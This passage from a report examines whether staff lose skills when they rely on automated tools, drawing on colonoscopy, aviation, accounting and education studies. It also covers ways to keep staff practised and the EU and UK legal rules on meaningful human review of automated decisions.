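| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The tool helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After they lost it, neither group differed significantly from where it had started. The inexperienced doctors' apparent lasting gain, to 36.3%, almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). The three inexperienced doctors who had found the fewest polyps at the start did only 56 of the 476 colonoscopies in the last stage. The odds ratio does not allow for differences between patients, who were older by then.

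For experienced doctors in the Norwegian study, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). A loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 is therefore unlikely for doctors like these, but a smaller loss is possible. The study left out polyps under 5 millimetres, so it could have missed a decline in finding those.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using the tool on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. If relying on a tool mainly makes people less watchful, they may recover once they know it is gone for good.

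A Japanese study makes that explanation less convincing. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) examined one hospital that had installed a tool in half of its examination rooms. Doctors worked both with and without it from 2021 to 2023, much as the Polish doctors did for three months. The analysis covered 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Detection without the tool did not decline. It improved among doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% and stayed about the same among the others.

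However, doctors can learn a lot in three years, and the hospital had no comparison group that never used the tool. Ordinary experience could have produced the whole gain, or hidden a loss of skill caused by the tool. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomed the result, also notes that some of the researchers had developed the tool.

The Japanese study has prompted a dispute about what the detection rate measures. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that in equal numbers of colonoscopies, doctors found 31 invasive cancers without the tool and 16 with it. They suggest that the tool may distract doctors with tiny polyps that hardly matter. A doctor's detection rate used to be a good sign of how carefully they inspected the bowel, but it may become less reliable if a tool raises it by marking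 harmless growths.

In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers say that the numbers are small and that the patients may have differed. The cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, so doctors would hardly have needed a tool to see them. The tool is therefore less likely to have helped, but it could still have distracted them. The dispute is about performance while the tool is on, but it is also relevant to skill, because a hospital that tracked only the detection rate would not notice if its doctors were getting better at finding small polyps and worse at finding dangerous ones.

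### Airline pilots

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, switching off different systems to see what the pilots could still do themselves. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying experience, and all had originally trained to fly and navigate without automation.

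The 16 pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even though only two of them ever practised without both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows how to steer. While flying by hand towards the airport, they strayed more than 300 feet from 5 of 48 assigned altitudes, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot. Some of their worst flying came when the automation was only partly on. After abandoning a landing, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds when they steered by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle on, but only 2 of 32 when they flew without the flight director or autopilot. Those mistakes may have come more from combining manual and automatic control than from lost hand-flying skills.

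Pilots had more trouble with the mental tasks that the flight computer normally handles than with flying by hand. Without the computer, they had to work out their position from radio beacons and remember what to do next, which none of them still practised. They missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of 4,686 feet, compared with an average of 732 feet for altitudes missed while flying by hand towards the airport. An error of several thousand feet suggests that a pilot lost track of a step, since unsteady hands would rarely take an aircraft that far off.

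The researchers also disabled the warning system and introduced instrument failures. Pilots had more frequent and more serious problems recognising failures and navigating than controlling the aircraft. Casner told Inside Science that keeping an up-to-date mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work".

About every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, the pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew without the autopilot or flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered less during automated flight tended to do better on the thinking tasks. Following what the computer is doing may help pilots keep their skill, but some pilots may just be better at both paying attention and doing the tasks.

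Casner and colleagues tested the pilots only once, so they could not show that any pilot's skills had declined. They describe a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' control of the aircraft held up well, but their memory for procedures and other thinking skills had declined significantly. However, those pilots had stopped flying completely, while a pilot who supervises a computer can still follow its work.

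### An accounting firm

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) examines an accounting firm that had relied on automated software for years. According to Digital Nation's *AI and skillsets*, the software handled fixed-asset accounting, which tracks the value of assets such as buildings and machines as they age. When the firm replaced it with a less automated system, the accountants could not do the work, and clients had major problems.

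The researchers explain the loss of skill as a cycle that starts when software works well and both staff and managers come to assume it will continue to. People then pay less attention to what the software is doing, stop keeping up their own knowledge and check the results less carefully. As they understand less of the task, they depend more on the software, and the cycle repeats. One accountant said that with automation, people don't start to "contemplate the deep origin of things".

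Staff and managers may not notice the loss of skill as it happens, because the software still produces correct accounts. The organisation may not find out that its staff can no longer produce those accounts themselves until it changes supplier or the system fails.

This evidence comes from one firm, and the researchers did not test the accountants before and after. But the staff could not do the task at all, which is harder to dispute than a 6-point drop in a detection rate. The software had also taken over much more of the work than the colonoscopy tool, which leaves the doctor to steer the camera, look at the screen and judge what is there. That difference may explain much of the contrast between the two cases.

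*What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (Rinta-Kahila, 2024) reports that the firm's accounting manager still considered the software highly beneficial and blamed complacency for the trouble. The manager could be right about both. Years of saved time may outweigh one difficult changeover, if the firm can relearn the task before the errors become expensive.

### Learners

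The AI company Anthropic ran a randomised trial in which 52 programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, and the others averaged 67%. The programmers had little time to learn, so the trial can't show whether the gap would last or close with experience. Anthropic sells AI coding tools and had no commercial reason to want this result.

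Bastani and colleagues found a similar pattern among nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey who practised maths with or without a language model. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse in a later exam where no one had a chatbot. Another group used a version that gave hints designed by teachers instead of full answers. They did even better on the practice problems, and did no worse in the exam than students who had practised without a chatbot.

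Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) argue in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* that people acquire an ability by trying, failing and revising, so a tool that does these things for them also keeps them from learning. This would account for the difference between the two chatbots, because a student who gets a hint still has to solve the problem.

It could also explain the best evidence that a tool can improve unaided skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six newly trained doctors in Poland. Three had learned colonoscopy with a tool that marks suspected polyps, and three without one. The study compared the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each doctor did alone, without a tool.

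The doctors trained with the tool found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found more sessile lesions (12.5% against 7.1%). They seem to have spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, although inspection time was missing for 38% of patients. Frequent marks on the screen during training may have taught them a lasting habit of looking more slowly and carefully.

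The study had 6,000 patients but only three trainees in each group, so one unusually careful doctor could produce much of the difference. The study also did not assign trainees at random. The reported confidence interval for the gain in adenoma detection (2.9 to 7.6 points) reflects the number of patients, which makes the result look more certain than it is. In Norway, inexperienced doctors kept no measurable gain after the tool was removed, but they had already done at least 100 colonoscopies before first using it.

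Oettl and colleagues are more optimistic about learning from tools. They cite a study of trainee radiologists who scored lung disease on chest X-rays with fewer errors and 22% better agreement when they used a tool. But this result only shows how well the trainees did with help. The Turkish students also did better with help, and then worse without it, so a study of learning has to include a test without the tool.

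### When a lost skill matters

People have always let some skills go. Oettl and colleagues compare medical AI to the calculator, which let mathematicians spend less time on arithmetic and more on harder problems. They argue that deskilling becomes a legitimate concern only once a tool fully automates a task, which they say is still far off in medicine. If the Polish result is even partly real, they underestimate the risk, because those doctors were still doing the whole examination themselves.

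The calculator is a good comparison for a task that nobody will have to do by hand again. It fits less well when the tool may be unavailable or when someone has to judge whether its answer is right. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues make a similar distinction. They consider the loss of an obsolete skill harmless, but see a problem when workers remain accountable for a task they no longer understand. A reviewer who has forgotten how to assess a case can still approve the decision, but can do little to protect the person concerned.

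Deciding which skills are obsolete is difficult because people may still need a skill to check the tool that replaced it. For example, a hospital might conclude that its doctors no longer need to spot polyps unaided because the tool does it well. It would then have nobody who could notice if a new version started to miss a certain kind of polyp.

The risk that social workers, judges and recruiters will lose skill is mostly inferred from other kinds of work. There is some reason for concern, because a risk score takes over the kind of thinking that pilots found hardest to keep up, such as combining many facts and noticing when one doesn't fit. But a score may also free people to practise other parts of the job, as it seems to have done for the Colorado social workers.

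Some staff may also have less skill to lose than their managers assume. People don't learn much from practice without feedback, and although doctors get laboratory results on the polyps they remove, a judge or recruiter may rarely learn whether a decision was right. An organisation can find out how good its staff are only by testing them without the tool, and it can tell whether they have got worse only if it has earlier results to compare. The Polish researchers could look for a decline because the centres had records from the months before the tool was introduced.

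## How can an organisation keep its staff able to work without the tool?

No organisation has the resources to preserve every skill that its software replaces. It needs some staff who can do urgent work when the tool fails, and some who know enough to notice when the tool is wrong. It also needs trainees to learn the skills that the harder parts of the job depend on, but it can let most other skills lapse.

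### Which skills to keep

How much skill staff need during an outage depends on how long the work can wait. In 2009 Air France flight 447 stalled and crashed into the Atlantic after its automatic system detected faulty airspeed readings and handed control to the crew. According to *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, investigators listed the lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude among the contributing causes. The pilots needed that skill immediately. Staff on a child abuse hotline might need to work without their tool within hours, while a breast screening clinic can usually leave the images until the tool is working again.

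Sometimes printed instructions are enough for staff to do a tool's task without practice. For example, court staff with a printed list of New York's point deductions could calculate a pretrial score during an outage.

Staff need to understand a task to check a tool that does it. The Journal of Accountancy's *How will accountants learn new skills when AI does the work?* discusses vouching, in which auditors compare recorded transactions with invoices and receipts. Software can now do much of this. Carl Mayes of the AICPA, an American accountants' association, says that people who supervise the software must understand the procedure "even if we're never going to do the procedure ourselves".

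Mayes may be right, but understanding can fade along with practice, as it did among the accountants who left fixed-asset work to software. An organisation that wants people to check work they never do themselves should therefore test them on files with known mistakes.

It is hard to tell which simple tasks teach people to do the difficult ones. Reading a family's whole file may be how a new social worker learns to recognise neglect, even if experienced colleagues can manage with a summary. A manager can ask those colleagues how they learned, but they will describe their own training, and there may be a quicker way. If the manager is unsure about a task, the organisation can keep it for trainees only, which takes less staff time than keeping it for everyone.

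### The case for letting skills go

Professions have long dropped skills when a tool did the work better, and the people they serve have often gained. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that people working with AI are often more capable than before. It says that there is only thin field evidence that they become less capable alone, and that pooled research on earlier technologies points the other way. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes that relying on a tool can also save time and mental effort. A doctor who spends an afternoon practising an obsolete task has less time for patients.

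Having staff practise without the tool can also harm people if the tool is more accurate than they are. In Microsoft's study of very hard diagnoses, the tool was right in 83% of cases and the physicians in 36%. A doctor with that success rate who diagnosed 20 such patients a year unaided would misdiagnose about nine more of them than the tool would. Few patients would accept that risk to keep their doctor able to work without the tool.

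Instead of relying on staff as the backup, a hospital worried about outages could buy a second tool from another supplier. This might cost less than keeping hundreds of doctors practised at working without a tool, and the second tool might make fewer mistakes than they would. The hospital could also look for faults by tracking patients' outcomes, without asking doctors whether they agree with each output.

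These arguments justify letting many skills go, but only while the tool is available and working. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) accepts that losing routine skills looks harmless if AI is always available and reliable, but points out that this reasoning fails where the tool is weakest or absent. A second tool could fail at the same time if it needs the same electricity and patient records. Outcomes can take years to show whether the tool was right, and when a judge detains someone, nobody finds out what that person would have done if released. In these situations, someone has to be able to judge the case directly.

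Practising without the tool on real patients can harm them, and the harm grows with the tool's advantage over unaided staff. Practising on old files or simulators avoids this harm, so staff should do more of their practice there as the tool improves.

### What aviation regulators recommend

Airlines have the most detailed guidance on maintaining skills for tasks that a machine usually does. In the United States, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), a safety alert from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights as well as in training. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) expands on this advice but is not binding. Separate regulations require pilots to practise certain manoeuvres by hand, such as flying without reliable airspeed readings.

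The FAA wants airlines to encourage pilots to occasionally fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, and perhaps entire flights. The captain decides when, based on the weather, the traffic, the time of day and the crew's experience. The FAA advises against blanket rules such as never flying by hand at night. It also advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them. Pilots should practise with different combinations of systems switched off.

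The FAA also warns that pilots repeat some hand-flown exercises so often that a good test result may be weak evidence of how they would cope with anything else. The agency suggests surprises, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out with no automatic throttle and no display showing how to steer. Accident and incident reports show that when pilots make mistakes flying by hand in abnormal situations, the problem is often their thinking.

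The simulator study by Casner and colleagues suggests that some kinds of practice may do too little to maintain skills. Eleven of the 16 pilots at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off but with the display still showing them how to steer. The researchers thought this probably did too little to keep up the skill of reading the instruments. Pilots who had rehearsed puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training handled the simulated failures no better than the others, possibly because the training covered only a few familiar failures. When the researchers made every airspeed reading wrong, 15 of the 16 pilots followed the false reading until the stall warning went off.

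European guidance is more cautious. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), encourages flying by hand in training and, where feasible, on ordinary flights. But it recommends that airlines assess the conditions carefully first, and use flight data to check whether flying becomes less precise. European airlines' policies range from requiring full automation except at take-off and landing to encouraging pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude.

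Monitoring can discourage staff from practising without the tool, even when it is meant to make that practice safe. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports on a survey of training managers and chief pilots at just over 20 airlines. Respondents said that pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear being flagged in the flight data, that many airlines discourage or ban it, and that less experienced pilots do it least. The survey covers few airlines and relies on managers' accounts of pilots, but the same problem could arise elsewhere. For example, a reviewer whose manager ranks everyone by speed and accuracy would have good reason not to volunteer for unaided cases.

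The FAA based its advice on studies of accidents and incidents, which can show that pilots lacked a skill but not how much practice would have preserved it. The FAA's refusal to set a quota is therefore reasonable, although it leaves airlines without a target.

### Where other professions differ

Flying by hand on a clear day adds very little risk for passengers, because a second pilot is watching and the crew can switch the autopilot back on. A patient whose doctor works without a more accurate tool may be misdiagnosed as a result, and there may be no second doctor to catch the mistake.

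Pilots also see their mistakes at once, because the instruments show when the aircraft has drifted off its altitude. Judges and recruiters seldom get such feedback, so an organisation has to supply it, for example by using old cases with known outcomes.

Casework also depends almost entirely on mental skills, which pilots lose sooner than manual ones. American rules reflect this difference. Casner and colleagues explain that pilots can go nearly two years without flying and still be allowed to fly by sight without passengers, but they lose the right to fly on instruments, which demands more thinking, after only six months. An annual refresher may be enough to maintain the skill of steering a camera through the bowel, but not the skill of weighing up a family's history.

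Practice without the tool can be easier to arrange in other professions than in aviation. An airline needs an expensive simulator to imitate a flight, while a welfare office can copy an old case file and remove the tool's score.

### Practice on real cases

Health Education England's *The risk of deskilling* suggests handling a proportion of cases manually. This would maintain clinicians' skills and let the hospital compare the tool with people on current patients. The comparison needs randomly selected cases. If doctors choose easy patients because that is safer, they will look better than they are and get no practice with hard cases.

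An organisation can easily estimate how many patients are affected when staff practise without the tool. If an endoscopist, a doctor who does colonoscopies, does 200 a year, 20 of them without the tool, and the tool adds five percentage points to the share of patients in whom the doctor finds an adenoma, then the doctor will find one in about one fewer patient a year (20 × 0.05) than if they always used the tool. These figures are invented, and many adenomas never turn into cancer.

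Suppose the tool is also down for ten of the doctor's colonoscopies each year, and that without practice the doctor's unaided detection rate would drop by six points. Practice would prevent six missed adenomas over ten years but cause ten, so preparing for outages would not justify it. Practice could still be worthwhile if it keeps the doctor more observant when the tool is on, or able to notice that a new version has started missing something.

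Nobody knows whether 20 unaided colonoscopies a year would be enough to maintain a doctor's skill. *AI as Teammate* (2026) calls restoring the lost practice the most straightforward remedy in principle. But the Polish doctors whose detection rate fell did nearly half of their colonoscopies without the tool in the months after it was introduced. If they did lose skill, they lost it despite plenty of unaided work. They may have needed feedback on what they missed, which ordinary work seldom provides.

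Under rotation, staff work whole shifts without the tool instead of scattered cases. The Japanese hospital with a tool in half of its examination rooms had a form of rotation, and its doctors' unaided detection did not decline, although the study had no comparison group. Rotation also tests the fallback process, because a team that works without the tool for a day can discover problems such as missing paper forms.

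Short, frequent shifts without the tool are safer for casework than long, rare ones, because pilots' mental skills faded within four months in the 1971 experiment. Half a day a week gives about as much practice as a single five-week block each year, but the block leaves a gap of almost eleven months.

Where the tool reads the same image or file as the person, staff can practise by recording their own judgement before they see the output, so the tool is still used in every case. Health Education England likewise suggests considering whether to hide the output from clinicians while they make their own assessment. Patients are no worse off if the clinician then follows the tool's advice when it is good, but clinicians often don't follow it.

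Two experiments lend some support to making people think before they get help. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles, and those who asked for AI help did worse after the researchers took it away. Participants chose whether to ask, so part of the difference may be due to the kind of people who asked. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback that discouraged people from leaving the whole answer to a language model. On a later test without the model, participants who received this feedback did about as well as people who had never had the model, so such designs may prevent a loss of skill without teaching anything extra.

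Recording each person's judgement before they consult the tool also lets the organisation track how well they work unaided. The measure is imperfect, because people may try less hard when they know the tool's help is available.

### Simulation

Simulation lets people practise rare and dangerous cases without risk to anyone. Casner and colleagues suggest that computer-based simulators could maintain pilots' navigation and fault-finding skills. A hospital could use recorded colonoscopies in the same way, and a county could use closed child protection files. Twenty files a year at half an hour each would take a social worker ten hours. The organisation could draw its practice cases from the same collection it uses for seeded errors.

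How the organisation decides that someone has practised enough also matters. *When technology advances faster than competence* (Lopes da Silva, Cordioli and colleagues, 2026), a paper on obstetrics and gynaecology in Brazil, recommends simulation courses that trainees finish by showing that they have mastered the skill. It cites research in which skills learned this way lasted longer and carried over better to real patients than skills learned by completing a set number of cases.

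Simulators leave out some of the difficulties of real work. In Halldale's report, Sunjoo Advani, who presented the airline survey, calls them forgiving and says that real flights involve fatigue, surprise and changing traffic. A social worker practising on a closed file likewise has no frightened parent on the phone and no other cases waiting. Simulation can show whether someone still knows how to assess a case, but it is weaker evidence that they could do it under pressure.

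### When trainees should get the tool

Lopes da Silva and colleagues compare giving trainees a decision tool too early to teaching them to use a calculator before they understand arithmetic. They describe a trainee who waits for the algorithm's risk score before forming a view, and gradually stops combining the patient's history with the examination findings. El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026), in *Deskilling dilemma*, want hospitals to schedule practice sessions without digital aids and to accept some inefficiency and risk during those sessions. Both papers offer expert opinion, and El Tarhouny and Farghaly acknowledge that there is little systematic evidence on deskilling in healthcare.

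When trainees should get access to a tool depends on what it does, though a single rule, such as requiring 100 cases first, is easy to enforce. Turkish students who used a chatbot that gave answers did worse in a later exam, but those whose chatbot gave hints did not. The few Polish trainees who learned with a tool that marks polyps did well when they worked without it. These findings support a strict rule for tools that give the diagnosis and a looser one for tools that show where to look.

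Patients also lose the tool's benefits when staff work without it, and the loss is greatest for beginners' patients if beginners gain most from the tool, as they did in the Norwegian colonoscopy study. A supervisor can reduce this loss by watching the tool's output on a separate screen while the trainee works without it, and stepping in if the trainee misses something. The trainee then gets practice with immediate feedback, and the patient still benefits from the tool, but this takes up the supervisor's time.

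Deloitte, one of the four largest accounting firms, has designed its training for new auditors around both doing audit work themselves and reviewing work done by AI. In ICAEW's *How Deloitte is reshaping its audit training for the AI age* (2026), Allee Bonnard, who runs the firm's UK audit business, describes a programme for graduates in England and Wales due to start in September 2026. Trainees carry out mock audits in groups. They do a cash reconciliation themselves, checking a company's cash records against its bank statements, and also review one produced by an AI tool. In their first year they take 12 of their 14 professional exams, instead of spreading them over three years, and do a placement. They move on to real audits in the second year.

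AI is taking over some of trainees' manual tasks, such as preparing letters that ask third parties to confirm a company's figures. Bonnard says juniors therefore need to be ready sooner for work that involves judgement. Glen McCracken, a critic, doubts that they will be. He argues that routine audit work helps to create professional judgement, according to PQ Magazine's *A dozen exams in 14 months*. A mock audit can teach the steps of a reconciliation, but a trainee who has done five may be less able to spot a suspicious figure than one who has done two hundred.

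There are no results yet to settle this. According to Deloitte's *Early Careers Opportunities in Audit & Assurance*, school leavers who join the firm stay on its existing four-year programme, but they would make a poor comparison group because they are younger and have no degree. Deloitte could learn more by asking the last graduates from the old programme and the first from the new one to find planted errors in the same set of accounts without software.

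### Testing for decline

*AI as Teammate* describes deskilling as easy to detect because people will do worse on assessments they once passed, but this requires someone to keep giving the assessments. Records of everyday work are no substitute because they mostly show how well people perform with the tool. *When the Scaffold Stays On* adds that a person who hands a task to the tool and one who uses it to learn can leave similar records.

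Ordinary work rarely produces enough unaided results to show whether one person's skill has declined. Suppose the endoscopist's unaided detection rate falls from 28% to 22%, roughly the size of the Polish decline. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, the hospital would need about 810 unaided colonoscopies from before it and 810 from after. At the hypothetical rate of 20 a year, it would take about 40 years to collect each set. Even if the doctor did all 200 of each year's colonoscopies without the tool, each set would take about four years.

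If forty doctors each did 20 unaided colonoscopies a year, a group of hospitals could pool the data from all 800 and compare one year with the next. This would show whether the doctors as a group had declined, but not which of them needed help. The hospitals would also have to allow for changes in their patients and in how much time doctors had.

Testing doctors on recorded clips shows sooner whether an individual's skill at spotting polyps has declined. A test set can include 100 clips with a polyp, while most real patients may have none. Everyone also sees the same clips, so differences between patients don't affect the comparison. A doctor who spots 80 of the 100 polyps one year and 65 in an equally difficult set the next has probably got worse. The set also needs clips without polyps, to count false alarms. Because someone else steered the camera, the test can't show whether the doctor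 still inspects the bowel thoroughly.

The organisation should first test staff before it introduces the tool, to get a baseline. It should also decide in advance what will follow a low score. If the usual consequence is extra practice, staff have less reason to fear the test than pilots have to fear their flight data. The organisation still has to set a minimum score for working alone when the tool is down, and it should tell staff that score before they take the test.

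## What do laws and regulators require of human review?

Most legal rules on human review cover who reviews, what authority that person has and when the review happens. They rarely require an organisation to show that its reviewers catch errors. The EU and the UK have some of the most detailed rules, and both changed them in 2026.

### Automated decisions in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has restricted automated decisions since 2018. Article 22 covers decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect. Refusing someone a benefit has a legal effect. A similarly significant effect is harder to define, but the regulation gives the examples of automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting without any human intervention.

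According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), an organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people must be able to have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In 2017 the EU's data protection authorities advised that human involvement has to be meaningful, not a token review. An employer therefore can't avoid Article 22 by having someone approve every score without reading it.

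In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 to SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay a loan but does not make the final lending decision. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency replied that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with poor scores.

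The ruling closes a gap that would have let the bank say its own employee made the decision and SCHUFA say it had made none. It also gives suppliers a legal reason to care how their customers use a score. However, a high rate of agreement between staff decisions and the score does not prove that a customer draws strongly on it, because staff who read every file will also agree with an accurate tool most of the time. A court would need to know what else the staff looked at.

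In February 2025 the same court ruled that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied in an automated decision. A company that considers these a trade secret must take that claim to an authority or court rather than simply refuse to explain. The right to contest a decision is hard to use without such an explanation, as the people who received Robodebt letters found.

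In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million, the largest recent penalty under Article 22, for automatically suspending drivers who had low customer ratings or whom its software suspected of fraud. Drivers whose ratings stayed low lost their accounts permanently. The fine was almost 2% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), and Uber has appealed. The authority found that no human had assessed the cases, so its decision gives little guidance on how much review would have been enough.

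### The AI Act

Article 22 does not apply to genuine decision support, but the EU's AI Act can. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* notes that a recruitment tool may count as high-risk under the act even when a human formally makes the final decision. The European Commission's *AI Act* page also lists credit scoring and exam scoring among the high-risk uses.

Article 14 of the act is mainly about how companies design these systems. A high-risk system must let the people overseeing it understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Its design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

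Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to use the system according to the supplier's instructions. They must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

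The duty to support human overseers gives a regulator grounds to object to an impossible caseload. But neither article specifies how long a review should take or what share of errors a reviewer should catch. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, since planted errors lowered even the trained physicians' scores in the Pakistani trial.

These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The European Parliament approved the package in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *AI Act* (2026) press release, and the Council of the EU then gave its final approval. According to Mondaq, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software that sorts CVs, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates,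 such as equipment for robot-assisted surgery.

The delay does not affect the GDPR, so an employer whose software rejects applicants without meaningful review can already be breaking the law, even though the AI Act's rules on the same software will not apply for another year.

The amendments also softened Article 4, which has applied since February 2025. It originally required suppliers and deployers to do what they could to ensure that their staff had a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. They now have to take measures that support AI literacy, but the law no longer requires any particular result. Mondaq advises companies to document their training without certifying each person's competence. The softer rule makes it easier for companies to comply by running a course that doesn't change anyone's decisions. But the stricter version might not have achieved much more, because people's knowledge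 of AI doesn't reliably predict how well they use a tool.

### The UK test

The UK used to have the same Article 22 as the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with new rules. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

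Under Part 5 of the act, *Data protection and privacy*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated assessment of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

An organisation may automate significant decisions if it tells people about them and lets people make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The rules are stricter for decisions based on sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. For these, the organisation needs the person's explicit consent. Without it, the decision must be authorised by law or required by a contract, and there must also be a substantial public interest in it. A hospital that wants to automate decisions based on patients' records therefore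 can't rely on the ordinary safeguards alone.

Police forces face a similar test under the *Data Protection Act 2018*, but it covers only decisions with an adverse effect. They can also withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, if someone meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as is reasonably practicable. The test for the intelligence services is much weaker. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, so a decision would apparently not count if an official could have objected to it but never looked at it.

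Ministers can also decide, with Parliament's approval, that certain kinds of case do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement. They could use this power to rule out quick sign-offs, or to approve a process whose reviewers have little influence in practice.

### The regulator's draft guidance

On 31 March 2026 the ICO published a draft explanation of the test. In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, human involvement is meaningful if the reviewer can:

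- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- influence the outcome;
- use their own discretion and authority to change the decision;
- understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, through suitable training and qualifications;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

Reviewers should do this for every decision about a person, before the decision takes effect. Spot checks aren't sufficient, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the tool doesn't count as human involvement either, since it happens long before any decision about a particular person. The ICO also expects organisations to record how a person took part.

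One of the draft's examples is a clocking-in system that flags an employee who has often been late. If a human resources manager reviews the data and then decides to issue a warning, the human involvement is meaningful. In another example, a bank's software sets customers' credit limits, and these decisions are solely automated because a person looks at a case only after the customer complains.

Software agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, make the test harder to apply. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the ICO wants organisations to assess the whole series, because human input at one point does not necessarily make the final outcome a human decision. For example, if an agent gathers evidence about a benefit claim, discards what it classes as irrelevant and drafts a refusal, an official who reads only the draft can't know what the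 agent left out.

The five criteria describe the conditions for a good review, but a reviewer can meet all of them and still miss most errors. The recruiters and bankers in the European Commission's experiment were free to reject their tool's advice, but they followed the discriminatory tool as closely as the fair one. An organisation that passes the legal test therefore still needs to check how well its reviewers perform.

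The draft was still not final at the end of November 2026. The consultation on it closed on 29 May, and in August Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026) reported that the final version was due that summer. On 30 September the Information Commission, a new body that still uses the initials ICO, took over the regulator's functions. Its report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described the ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming" on 13 November, and the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* did the same on 24 November.

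Since 12 May 2026 the regulator has had a legal duty to write a statutory code of practice, but Arnold & Porter do not expect it to take effect until 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, which they don't have to do with ordinary guidance. The test is already law, and a company that breaks the rules on automated decisions risks a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

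### What the regulator found in recruitment

The ICO also examined how employers use recruitment tools, speaking with about 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the findings on human review.

Most of the employers believed they were using their tools for decision support. The tools typically scored each candidate's application or test answers for "fit", and hiring managers had to look at the scores and pick candidates for the next stage by hand. But employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of candidates who ranked near the bottom.

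In one case study, the tool rates each candidate green, amber or red, and the manager has access to everyone's answers. The manager was trained to review all the scores. In practice, the manager starts with the green candidates, may look at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a person clicked the button for each.

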